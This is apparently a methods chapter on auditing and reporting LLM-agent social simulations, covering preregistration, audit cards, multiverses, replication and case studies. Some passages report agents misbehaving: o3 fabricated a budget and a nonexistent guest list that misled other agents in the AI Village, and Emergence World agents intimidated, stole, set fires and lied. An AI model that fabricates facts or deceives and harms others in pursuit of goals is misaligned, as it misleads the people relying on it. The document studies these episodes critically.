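Cummins also asked whether some configurations did well on every measure. He scored each one on how well it ranked the people on each scale, how well it matched the spread of answers on each scale, and how closely it recovered the correlation. Of the ten possible pairs of these five scores, six showed no clear relationship. In two pairs, configurations that did better on one score tended to do better on the other, and in the remaining two they tended to do worse. Cummins writes that good performance on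 one criterion often went with poor performance on another, but it was more common for two scores to be largely unrelated. A team therefore has to decide what its simulation must get right before it chooses a configuration.

The small human sample limits how much these comparisons can show. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. Simulated samples were typically off by 0.26, which is hardly worse. The configuration that most often predicted better than the human half had no demographic information, so it can't have succeeded by simulating those particular people.

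In the second study, Cummins reanalyzed a well-known result by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to reproduce the pattern of associations among answers to an American election survey. Their simulated pattern correlated at 0.72 with the human one. Of Cummins's 66 alternative configurations, 53 gave enough usable output for the full analysis, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information. In the first study, similar settings ranked in the bottom third at recovering the correlation between the scales.

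Cummins therefore advises researchers to choose a configuration using one part of their human data and test it on the rest, against a criterion they set beforehand. He also warns against assuming that his results carry over to agent-based simulations, where the relevant choices probably differ.

Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They listed 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing and other prompt choices, and tested 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The gap between simulated supporters of the two parties persisted on all three questions, with a consistent direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases. The size of the gap was less trustworthy, since on the questions they considered well posed it was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the real one.

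The choice that mattered most also depended on the topic. For gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variation in answers and the model 6.5%. For the other two topics, the model mattered most, so a team can't rely on a study of another topic to learn which choices it can safely ignore.

### The audit card and TRAILS

The closest equivalent to these comparisons for interacting agents is the work of Ye and colleagues. Their experiments on persona format and echo chambers led them to propose a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which lists 13 kinds of change that a team could test. They also proposed the Social Simulation Audit Card, a form that links those tests to a claim.

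TRAILS separates changes to the simulated world and its agents from changes to how the prompt presents them:

| Part of TRAILS | Kinds of change | Example in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Design, single agent | Model; agent specification; internal state and reasoning; memory | Ines remembers two days instead of four |
| Design, interaction | Interaction protocol; interventions | Villagers meet in pairs instead of in a hall |
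| Design, whole system | Environment structure; population and scale | The village has forty households |
| Representation | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording; presentation of history; sequence of interactions | Ines's persona is a table instead of prose |

TRAILS doesn't cover measurement, which Ye and colleagues treat as a later stage. In the invented example of the talking villagers, the choice of measure affected the curve more than anything else, and a TRAILS audit alone would have missed it. A team therefore needs both the card and a preregistered measure.

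The card has five steps:

1. State the claim, what kind of evidence the simulation provides for it, how far it is meant to apply, and what would count as preserving it.
2. Place each planned change in TRAILS and decide whether it is context-relevant or only a software choice.
3. Register the changes, the baseline, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for preserving the claim. List what the audit will leave out.
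4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect, and whether the claim met the criterion.
5. Set the claim's scope by giving one of four verdicts.

A claim is *robust* if it survives every change tested, and there were enough runs and coverage to tell. It is *scope-limited* if it holds under only some of the conditions relevant to its context. It is *implementation-sensitive* if a choice that shouldn't matter, such as persona format, substantially changes the conclusion. If the evidence is too thin to decide, the verdict is *inconclusive*.

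Ye and colleagues filled in cards for their own experiments with GPT-5.2. The claim that agents cooperate stably in the Prisoner's Dilemma was implementation-sensitive because persona format had a large effect. The claim that their social network produced an echo chamber was inconclusive. Several settings changed the strength of the pattern, but the researchers had no fixed threshold for what counts as an echo chamber, so they couldn't say whether any change had made it disappear. Adding more runs to the 30 they had per condition would not have solved this problem.

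Researchers can disagree about the second step. Ye and colleagues classified the number of posts in a feed and the chance that an agent is active as context-irrelevant for their claim. But platforms show different numbers of posts, and some people log on more often than others. If changing these settings changed the results, a researcher who had classified both as context-relevant could present that as a finding about social media rather than a sign of fragile software.

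Audit results can also vary between studies. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues reported that doubling the feed from 5 to 10 posts raised GPT-5.2's stance assortativity by 0.030 (p = 0.014), while changing the chance of being active had no significant effect. In their later paper, the feed's effect was 0.001, and activity clearly mattered instead. They present the later paper as an extension of the earlier one but don't discuss the reversal. They call its comparisons prespecified but mention no public registration, so readers can't check what they had planned.

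### A card for the village

For its study of visible draws, the team could fill in a card like this one.

The claim is that more of these agents keep to two buckets when neighbors can see their draws. It concerns a mechanism in groups of agents over ten days and is not a prediction about people.

The claim survives a change if the whole 95% interval for the effect is above two households, and it fails if the whole interval is below two. Otherwise the result is undecided.

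**Planned runs.** The baseline and five changes, each with 16 visible-draw runs and 16 hidden-draw runs, for a total of 192.

**Results.** These figures are invented and assume that compliance varies between runs with a standard deviation of three households.

| Configuration | TRAILS category | Context-relevant? | Extra compliant households (95% interval) | Claim survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
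| Baseline | | | 6.1 (3.9 to 8.3) | Yes |
| Personas as tables | Format | No | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.6) | Yes |
| History as sentences | Presentation of history | No | 5.8 (3.6 to 8.0) | Yes |
| Another company's model | Model | No | 4.9 (2.7 to 7.1) | Yes |
| Villagers can't talk | Interaction protocol | Yes | 4.6 (2.4 to 6.8) | Yes |
| Well refills twice as fast | Environment structure | Yes | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.6) | No |

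**Verdict.** Scope-limited. Visibility increases compliance when the well refills slowly. The audit did not cover memory settings, the number of households or longer runs.

If the tabular personas had produced the −0.6 instead, the verdict would have been implementation-sensitive.

Few teams have the budget for 192 long runs. Using four runs per condition reduces the total to 48, but it widens the baseline interval to about 0.9 to 11.3 and leaves even the main result undecided. A team limited to 48 runs would do better to test fewer changes, with enough runs for each, and list the rest as untested. Ye and colleagues say that even an exploratory study should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model.

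### Is preregistration worth it when runs are cheap?

Horton and colleagues, economists who estimate that an experiment takes a dollar and 30 seconds, see little benefit in preregistering something so cheap. They argue that preregistration works for studies on people because the expense already discourages repeated attempts. Vaccaro thinks the low price is a reason to preregister, because a team can search through many cheap attempts without readers knowing. Vaccaro adds that researchers now commonly register meta-analyses, even though reanalyzing published studies also costs almost nothing.

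Horton and colleagues are right that a skeptical reader can rerun a one-dollar experiment with different prompts, and a rerun may be more convincing than any preregistration. But this check works only if someone actually does the rerun, and the argument doesn't apply to a simulated village whose main runs cost thousands of dollars.

Publishing the code has a similar limit. It lets others repeat the final version of a study, but it usually omits the eleven prompts the team abandoned. Vaccaro adds that reviewers rarely have the time or money to search for alternatives, while the original team already knows what it tried.

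Preregistration can't stop a dishonest team from running everything first, keeping what worked and registering it afterward. But such a team would have to lie in a public document, because the registration includes a required pilot history and a statement that data collection hasn't begun. Dated logs would make the lie easier to expose. Preregistration is probably more useful to honest teams, who may otherwise forget how many versions they tried or which outcome they first expected.

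Preregistration limits only what a team can present as a planned test, so the team can still report unexpected behaviors. Some researchers worry that a fixed plan will discourage discovery, since many interesting behaviors turn up when nobody is looking for them. But if the villagers unexpectedly put Tomas on trial, the team can report the trial as a surprise and preregister a new study to see whether it recurs.

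The evidence that preregistration helps comes mainly from research on people. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered psychology papers reported smaller effects and more null results than other papers. Preregistration could produce this pattern by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also differ in other ways. Work in this field can already be preregistered, and *The PIMMUR Principles* did so for its audit of 576 simulation studies.

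### Which versions belong in the set?

Any single preregistered configuration is somewhat arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests preregistering a set of configurations and a rule for combining the results. Statisticians call such a set a multiverse. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider a multiverse a valuable tool but warn against taking it too seriously.

Their main concern is that a multiverse can mix sensible and senseless analyses. They describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same data on teenagers and digital technology, where running hundreds of analyses didn't settle which ones were reasonable. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other disputed some of the choices, drew its own curve, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

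Some versions may not answer the same question. In another case that Rohrer and colleagues describe, a critic reanalyzed a multiverse with very mixed results and found that much of the variation came from models that made no sense once the research question was clear. The invented curve about talking villagers has a similar problem because it mixes what the villagers say with how much they draw. Its median effect of +2.5 households describes neither, so the team should report a separate curve for each measure.

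Readers also tend to mistake the percentage of versions showing an effect for the probability that the effect is real. The versions in a specification curve are not independent, and a team can raise the percentage by adding near-copies of a favorable one. Formal tests don't avoid this problem. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) criticizes the usual test for specification curves because it tests the median effect, but still recommends the curve for exploring how much a result depends on the analysis.

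These criticisms matter more as multiverses become easier to produce. In a February 2026 blog post, Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the multiverse paper, notes that people can already give an AI agent an empirical paper and have it generate a multiverse. A simulation team could likewise ask an agent for two hundred variations on its village, many of which would be pointless. The team should therefore write down a reason for each version before the first run. A reader who rejects a reason can then leave out that version and see whether the conclusion changes.

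## Reporting striking episodes

A team that preregisters its study can still report surprises, and a long run produces many. Suppose the village team reads its ten days of logs with no particular question in mind. It skims hundreds of exchanges about bread and weather, comes to Ines's speech at the well, and decides to open its paper with the speech. It then has little reason to look further for another villager whose speech everyone ignored. The team describes the speech accurately, but readers can't tell whether such speeches are common in the village or whether the team found the only one.

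### How often something surprising happens

Suppose a team would find fifty kinds of event worth reporting, such as a speech, a theft, a wedding or a new god, and each kind has an independent 2% chance of appearing in a run. The chance that a single run contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The chance that ten runs contain none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one of the fifty kinds | Chance of one particular kind |
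|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 18% |

A team that looks for any good story will almost certainly find one. If that story is a wedding, there is an 82% chance that ten new runs will not produce another.

Real surprises aren't independent. A village with a theft is more likely to have a trial, so surprises cluster in some runs and are absent from others. This lowers the 64% chance that a run contains at least one surprise. The average is still one kind of surprise per run, because fifty kinds at 2% each add up to one regardless of clustering. However, fifty may be too few, since nobody writes the list beforehand and events are added when someone notices them.

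Long logs have the same effect as many runs. Akkil and colleagues recorded 70,489 actions across the five worlds of Emergence World. Something that happens once in 10,000 actions would turn up about seven times in a log of that length.

### Project Sid: roles, taxes and a religion

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker et al., 2024) reported that agents in Minecraft took up specialized roles, followed and amended tax rules, and spread a religion. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Altera, used GPT-4o, so the results are now of historical interest. Their published prompts show that the three findings rest on very different evidence.

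| Finding | Size and length | Runs | What the researchers wrote in | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 30 agents, 20 minutes | 3 per condition | A shared goal, and where to farm, mine and find animals | Agents without the social module |
| Taxes | 29 agents, 20 minutes | 4 per condition | A 20% tax, a voting procedure, three campaigners | A constitution that couldn't change; agents with fewer modules |
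| Religion | 500 agents, 2.5 hours | 1 | 20 priests determined to convert others | None |

In the first experiment, all thirty agents had the same personality and the same goal of surviving and building an efficient village, yet they divided into farmers, miners, guards, blacksmiths and other roles. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program showed the model what the other agents were doing and prompted it for a subgoal. The prompt also instructed the model to set a new subgoal only if the agent had none or had already accomplished its current one. GPT-4o then inferred each agent's role from five consecutive subgoals. Some of the persistence that the researchers reported was therefore behavior that the prompt required.

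The ablation is stronger evidence. When whole villages ran without the social module, which tracks other agents' goals and intentions, their agents took up similar roles and kept changing them. This supports the claim that agents need information about one another to divide up work. If these agents were also told to keep their subgoals, that instruction alone can't produce lasting roles. The researchers also found scouts and strategists only in villages whose shared goal was a military society, and curators only in villages whose goal was an artistic one, but those roles follow almost directly from the goals.

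The tax experiment has the best design of the three. Halfway through each run, 25 ordinary agents got a new constitution based on amendments they had voted on. Payments rose after pro-tax campaigns and fell after anti-tax campaigns. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed constant even though the campaigners were still campaigning, so the new law, not persuasion alone, seems to have changed behavior. However, the researchers had scheduled the feedback, the vote and the new law to the second. They had also told an anti-tax campaigner that the rate should be around 5 to 10%, and the new rate in the anti-tax run they describe was 5 to 10%.

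Ahn and colleagues report one anecdote from this experiment rather well. Between tax collections, most agents scattered to gather resources, but a guard stayed by the chests that held the taxes. The researchers add that the guard did this in multiple runs, so readers know it wasn't a single accident, though an exact count would have been better.

The religion was Pastafarianism, a real parody faith whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. An agent became a "direct convert" by saying "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" and an "indirect convert" by saying "pasta" or "spaghetti". Agents could move up this scale but not down. An agent that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert for the rest of the run, and the total number of converts could never fall. Ahn and colleagues report that it was still rising after two hours. A run without priests would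 have shown how often agents use these words anyway.

Ahn and colleagues disclose most of this. They describe the religion as a fixed doctrine that they introduced, and they write that agents built on human knowledge can't show how institutions such as democracy arise from nothing. Later descriptions are less precise. Akkil and colleagues list the spread of religion among Project Sid's "emergent civilizational behaviors" without mentioning the priests.

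### The AI Village's reading in the park

In the AI Village, several agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue a goal together and talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In June 2025, the agents held a public story reading in San Francisco. In its *Season 2 Recap*, AI Digest, which runs the project, called the reading the first event ever organized by AI.

The agents did much of the work. They wrote an interactive story, made the slides and the sign-up form, advertised on Twitter and recruited a facilitator. When one branch of the story failed during the reading, an agent fixed the slides while the audience waited.

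AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, and the recap also record what people contributed:

- **The goal.** The agents first wanted to write a story. The organizers hinted that this was a little underwhelming, and the agents added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people.
- **The venue.** In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, while one of them, OpenAI's o3, relied on a budget it had invented. An organizer then told them to stop looking, pick a public park and not get a permit.
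- **The guest list.** The agents spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. o3 had invented the list, another agent had created an empty file for it, and the story had entered all their memories. They also came to believe that they had lost sign-ups, until an organizer told them that this was false. Three days later, one of them checked the form and found eight real sign-ups.
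- **Technical help.** Visitors told the agents that the form was broken and taught them to paste links instead of retyping them. The organizers supplied someone to livestream the event.

The facilitator was Larissa Schiavo, who had answered an agent's tweet the day before. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she recalls bringing a laptop and satellite internet, and says the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. Attendance therefore depended partly on her social circle.

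The event was still genuine, but these details limit the claim to what agents can do when people step in at difficult moments. Nobody knows whether the agents would have found a place by themselves. In their only attempt, they were still looking after more than three weeks when the organizer stopped them.

The accounts also differ on simple facts. The timeline gives about 25 guests and the recap gives 23. According to the timeline, the audience voted at the second branch to trust the hero's friend, while Schiavo remembers that it voted to join the authorities. A language model wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. A recording of the livestream could settle the question.

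In the event's oddest moment, a stranger from a running group offered the audience leftover cheese pizzas while the agents were trying and failing to order cheese pizza for Schiavo. According to all three accounts, the agents had nothing to do with the offer. If nobody had been watching what the agents were doing, the pizzas might have looked like their greatest success of the evening.

AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes another event that the AI Village held in San Francisco, in June 2026. This time the agents used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The organizers set the goal and assigned Schiavo to help from the first day, and she arranged a paid venue. More than 70 people signed up, but 15 came, a smaller audience than in 2025 despite the better models and additional support. The two events differed in too many ways to tell what caused the drop, and attendance is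 a poor measure of how well agents organize events.

### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, screenshots of its agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion called Crustafarianism spread across social media. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network study, calls the religion's rapid development the most striking topic it found. Many of the largest topics were duller. One consisted of 644 Chinese-language posts about AI agents and identity, and three others contained 643 posts, mostly commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

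Most people saw an even narrower selection. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research showing that 10% of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A screenshot from the top of the forum therefore shows a very unusual post, whoever wrote it.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) takes for granted that the interactions involved no human users. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects good reasons to doubt this. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and reporters found that a flaw let people post as any agent.

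Li then tried to measure how much people had intervened. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, wakes each one on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post right away would disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

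Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The dataset covered 55,932 agents, so more than four-fifths had posted too little to classify.

The measure is clever, but it detects whether posts follow a schedule, not who wrote them. A person can write a post and have a script publish it on the hour. An agent without any human help can also look irregular, because it decides whether to post each time it wakes. If it posts with probability *p* each time, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score 0.71 and count as unclear. Interruptions can have a larger effect. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give a CoV of about 1.5, well into the human-influenced range. A security breach took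 Moltbook offline for about 44 hours during the study, so how the calculation treats that gap matters a great deal.

Li's attempts to validate the labels are not convincing. Promotional language and the profiles of the agents' owners showed no significant association with posting rhythm (P = 0.20 and 0.42). Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but it means the other two signals don't support the labels. Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again, but gives contradictory accounts of which accounts returned first. In one passage, Li writes that human-operated accounts did, citing the fact that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. In another, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration.

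Li traced the founding post of Crustafarianism to January 29 and to an account whose posts were irregularly timed. Li considers the religion's absurd humor typical of human writing, but language models can write absurd announcements too. After the shutdown, the share of posts about the religion fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, which Li attributes to the absence of people who had been promoting it. However, a fall after the shutdown doesn't identify a human author, because the phrase "my human", which Li traces to the platform's instructions, fell even more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%.

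Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories. That may be true, but the timing data can't establish it. Even without that data, a more cautious conclusion is possible. People could post as any agent, so the posts alone can't show that agents founded a religion by themselves, or rule it out. There was also only one Moltbook, and nobody can rerun its first week. Whoever wrote the posts, it is informative that even before the shutdown only 0.51% of them, about one in 200, concerned the religion that helped make the site famous.

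### Crime in Emergence World

Emergence World was the simulated town that made news in 2026. Fortune (2026) presented its results as a cautionary tale about autonomous AI systems, and Live Science followed in September with *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Akkil and colleagues published the prompts, so readers can see what the agents were shown.

Each agent had a need called Influence. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, next to a warning that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role was to create productive conflict, if necessary through physical confrontation, and another's was to gather secrets and take what it could.

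These texts made crime an obvious option but not an inevitable one. All five worlds had the same instructions, and all ten agents in the Claude-only world survived without committing a crime. A headline about agents that turn to crime to survive leaves out this counterexample. Akkil and colleagues report that the broad pattern held across several runs of each configuration, but they don't say how many, and their figures come from one "representative" run of each.

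On their company's website, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the world with mixed models. According to the paper, that world had two Claude agents, and only one of them, Kade, used such tactics. Kade made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions. All three were against Flora, an agent that had burned down Kade's home.

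In the all-Claude world, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions, but that difference is weak evidence of a change. At a rate of 3 in 4,122, an agent would complete 1,826 actions without a violation about 26% of the time if violations were independent. Kade's three violations came from one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three. The all-Claude world also had no arsonist, and Kade's violations may simply have been retaliation. The website's suggestion that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbors would need more evidence.

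The website also describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal. This is probably the project's most quotable episode, but it isn't among the three that the paper presents in detail. The environment let agents remove one another by vote, so an agent didn't need to invent a way to take part in its own removal. Even the crime totals need care, because the website gives 352 for the mixed world, while the paper's figures for individual agents add up to 237.

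### What one episode can prove

Akkil and colleagues argue that some behavior is visible only in individual episodes. On day 12 Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town, with predictions to check later, and built a monument to dead agents. No score for governance or crime would have captured this, and Akkil and colleagues treat the works as the evidence.

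The monument shows that an agent in this configuration can build one. But Lovely's role description included instructions to preserve shared history and create rituals, and the general prompt described scientific exploration as "the richest calling" in the town. Only runs without those lines could show how much they influenced the agent's behavior.

An episode can prove that something is possible under one configuration, which includes whatever people did during the run. This is sometimes all a study needs. If a company claims that its agents never steal, one verified theft refutes the claim. Other claims need more, as the example of Ines's speech shows:

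| Claim | Evidence needed besides the episode |
|---|---|
| A villager can persuade neighbors to ration water | A complete log that shows no outside help |
| Villagers often do this | A count over new runs |
| The meeting hall makes it happen | Runs with and without the hall |
| Language-model agents tend to organize themselves | Other models, prompts and environments |

### A reporting standard

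A team that wants to tell a striking episode should report six things with it.

1. **How it found the episode.** The team should state which logs it read, how much of each, what it searched for and when it stopped. If a visitor or a language model pointed the episode out, readers should know that too.
2. **How often it happens.** The team should define the episode clearly enough for someone else to recognize it, then count it in new runs and give an interval for the rate. The run where the team found it doesn't belong in the count. If an event happens in 2% of runs, a set of ten that includes the discovery run will show an average rate of 11.8%.
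3. **Near misses and counterexamples.** In the Grok world, Akkil and colleagues found about 25 offers to buy votes. Across all five worlds, they could confirm only two completed deals and no completed bribes. A paper that quoted one of the offers would have made the town look far more corrupt than it was.
4. **What people did.** The team should list every message, correction, restart and change of settings during the run, with times. AI Digest's timeline is useful because it includes the organizers' instructions.
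5. **The full log.** This means the prompts, retrieved memories and actions as well as the dialogue. Summaries can help readers find their way around, but they introduce errors of their own.
6. **Blind coding.** People who don't know the hypothesis should decide which excerpts count. They should get the excerpts in random order, mixed with ordinary ones, and without labels that show the experimental condition.

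Raw agreement between coders is misleading when an event is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 2 of 100 excerpts as a rebellion but choose different ones. They agree on 96 excerpts, although they don't agree on a single rebellion. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The coders' *p*ₒ is 0.96 and their *p*ₑ is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so κ is about −0.02, which means their agreement is no better than chance.

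A long run can produce too much text for researchers to read in full. A language model can help with the first search, but its findings still need checking. In Emergence World's mixed world, a model flagged 28 actions as deception. Akkil and colleagues compared them with the town's records and confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not verify the other 9. The model had sometimes flagged a true complaint about a theft or a fire as a lie. Repeated actions can also inflate a count. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes, because an agent that told the same lie to five neighbors produced five flags.

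For the speech at the well, a report that meets this standard could be quite short. The numbers here are invented:

> Two team members read the full log of the first run and chose this speech because an agreement followed it. The team then made 16 new runs. Coders who did not know the hypothesis found a speech about water in nine of them. Villagers reached an agreement within a day in three of those nine and ignored the speech in the other six. In two of the seven runs without a speech, villagers agreed on a limit anyway. The program crashed once, in run 11, and the team restarted it from the last save. All logs are public.

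In these runs, villagers reached an agreement in three of the nine villages with a speech and two of the seven without one. The speech in the first run did happen, but the team has no evidence that speeches help villagers agree.

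## Replicating and auditing published studies

Suppose the village team publishes its code, prompts and logs, and a second team wants to check whether the paper is right. The second team could rerun the same code on the same model to see whether it gets the same numbers and how much they vary by chance. It could rebuild the village from the paper's description alone to see whether the result depends on a detail the paper leaves out. Or it could change the conditions, such as by using another model or replacing the well with a shared pasture, to see how widely the claim holds.

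People use "replication" for several kinds of check, and a failure means something different in each. If the same code gives a different result, the first team probably reported a lucky run. If a village rebuilt from the paper's description behaves differently, either team may have made a mistake, or the paper may omit something important. If the simulated villagers agree on a limit for using a well but not a pasture, the first paper's numbers may all be correct, but its main claim may be too broad.

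Researchers have rerun the Smallville party only a few times. Choi and colleagues ran it three times, but with modified code and a newer model. Thirty runs of the original code on the original model would show whether five guests was a typical turnout, and thirty more without Isabella's starting intention would show how many agents visit the cafe anyway. Yu and colleagues built a cheaper version of Smallville's agents in 2024. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that Yu and colleagues compared this version with the original only by printing some of the agents' answers, without any numbers.

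### What gets in the way

Companies withdraw old models, and researchers outside the company can then no longer exactly repeat the studies that used them. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) repeated a study of negotiating agents mostly with downloadable models, and used the cheaper GPT-4o mini in place of the original's GPT-4.

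Researchers need a study's prompts to rebuild it. García and colleagues couldn't find the prompts for the original ablation, so they inferred them from those that were available. *The PIMMUR Principles* excluded every study that offered neither prompts nor a link to code, but some of the remaining studies still had links to empty repositories or prompts with parts missing. Even complete code can stop working. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found outdated dependencies and broken setup files in the code for GovSim, the simulation of shared resources. The original researchers repaired the files after hearing about the problem.

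Cost matters most when testing a claim under many conditions. Larooij and Törnberg give an example with 100 agents, 100 steps and ten interactions per agent per step, or 100,000 model calls. At 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, one run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and $5,000. For the more capable GPT-4.1, they give $100 per run and $500,000 for the whole set, but 1,000 runs at $100 each come to $100,000. The real cost could be higher than either figure, because an agent with a persona and retrieved memories needs far more than 100 tokens of input.

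Researchers also get little credit for replications, since most journals and conferences prefer new results. Three of the five reproductions described below came from the University of Amsterdam, mostly from students, and Curvo and colleagues paid the model fees themselves. One journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, published at least four of the five.

### The PIMMUR audit

Repeating one study takes weeks, so *The PIMMUR Principles* checks many studies against a short list of faults. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors preregistered their plan in June 2026, revised it once before screening any papers, and explain each change. For example, they widened the search terms because the registered ones had missed papers they knew about.

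Each letter of the name stands for a criterion:

| Criterion | What a study needs in order to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, role or something similar | 85.4% |
| Interaction | What one agent does reaches the others, directly or through the environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompts don't push agents toward the reported result | 46.7% |
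| Unawareness | Models can't tell from the instructions what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and 14 (2.4%) met all six. The other 37 or so failed none of the criteria the auditors could score, but left out information about at least one.

The 91.1% sounds worse than it is because it counts every study that failed even one criterion. If 70% of studies met each of six unrelated criteria, 88% would still fail at least one. The rates for each criterion are more informative. Most studies give their agents personas, memories and someone to talk to. The common faults are in what the prompts reveal or request and in what the researchers compare the results with.

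To test Unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. A study failed if at least three of the six identified it. The six were usually not the models that had played the agents, so a study that ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023 can fail because a 2026 model recognizes its design, perhaps because the paper was in its training data. In the auditors' pilot review, older models had recognized 50.8% of experiments, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. They may be right, but the two figures come from different sets of prompts, since the pilot covered 39 papers and the audit covered 576 studies.

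The figure for steering is less certain. The auditors report that 50.6% of prompts constrained the outcome, but this is an average of six models' judgments, which ranged from 27% for Gemini-3.7-Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6-Terra. When the auditors compared the models' judgments with human judgments of 33 simulations, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, partly because the models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions that the human judges considered acceptable. It is safe to conclude that steering is common, but the estimate that it affects half of prompts is imprecise.

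### Questions about the criteria

Two of the auditors drafted the criteria after reading the 39 pilot papers, and two others checked those papers for further faults. Other researchers might have chosen different criteria. None of the six concerns the number of runs or whether the result holds when the prompt is reworded, so a study with one run and one prompt could pass the audit.

The auditors write that the audit's criteria don't apply to research on whether a group of AI agents shows some behavior, if nobody claims that people would do the same. The naming game is research of this kind. But the audit's rules for including a study don't require a claim about people, so some studies may have failed criteria that didn't apply to them.

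Missing information also makes the audit's pass rates uncertain. Suppose that 40 of 100 studies pass a criterion, 40 fail, and 20 don't report enough to tell. The audit would leave out the 20 and give a pass rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all 20 fail, to 60%, if all 20 pass. The auditors call their rates upper bounds because they assume, plausibly, that researchers who don't publish their prompts followed the criteria less often. The 91.1% doesn't depend on this assumption, since missing information can hide further failures but can't undo the ones already found.

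### Five reruns

The auditors also reran five experiments. They chose studies that had complete code, made claims about human behavior, and violated Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The reruns therefore show what can happen when researchers fix one of these faults in a study, not what would happen to a typical study.

| Experiment | Original claim | What the auditors changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
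| Fake news | Agents show human-like confirmation bias and come to believe a false story | Removed the instruction to show this bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents arrange friendships and enmities in the patterns that a theory predicts | Added personalities, hid the list of who liked whom, let agents talk | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Messages become distorted as agents pass them on | Removed the instruction to be accurate | Distortion grew faster |
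| Herding | Agents drop their own answer to follow the majority | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a conversation | Agents switched less often |
| Network growth | A few agents end up with a large share of the friendships | Hid how many friends each agent had, let newcomers talk to everyone | Much the same pattern |

The fake-news experiment is one of the cleanest tests because it compares the same simulation with and without one instruction. Agents given the instruction quoted it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. The result also depended on the story. Nearly all groups rejected scientific falsehoods, such as a hurricane at the equator, within five rounds. The paper reports p = 0.011 for a *t* of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom, but the correct value is about 0.0004. This error doesn't change the conclusion.

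**Social balance.** A third of the groups in the rerun were still balanced, although the auditors write that balance "vanishes". If balance requires both members of each pair to feel the same way, only five of the 64 possible starting arrangements of likes and dislikes among three agents, or 7.8%, were balanced. The agents in the rerun therefore still moved toward balance, perhaps because they tended to stay friends with everyone, and three mutual friends count as balanced.

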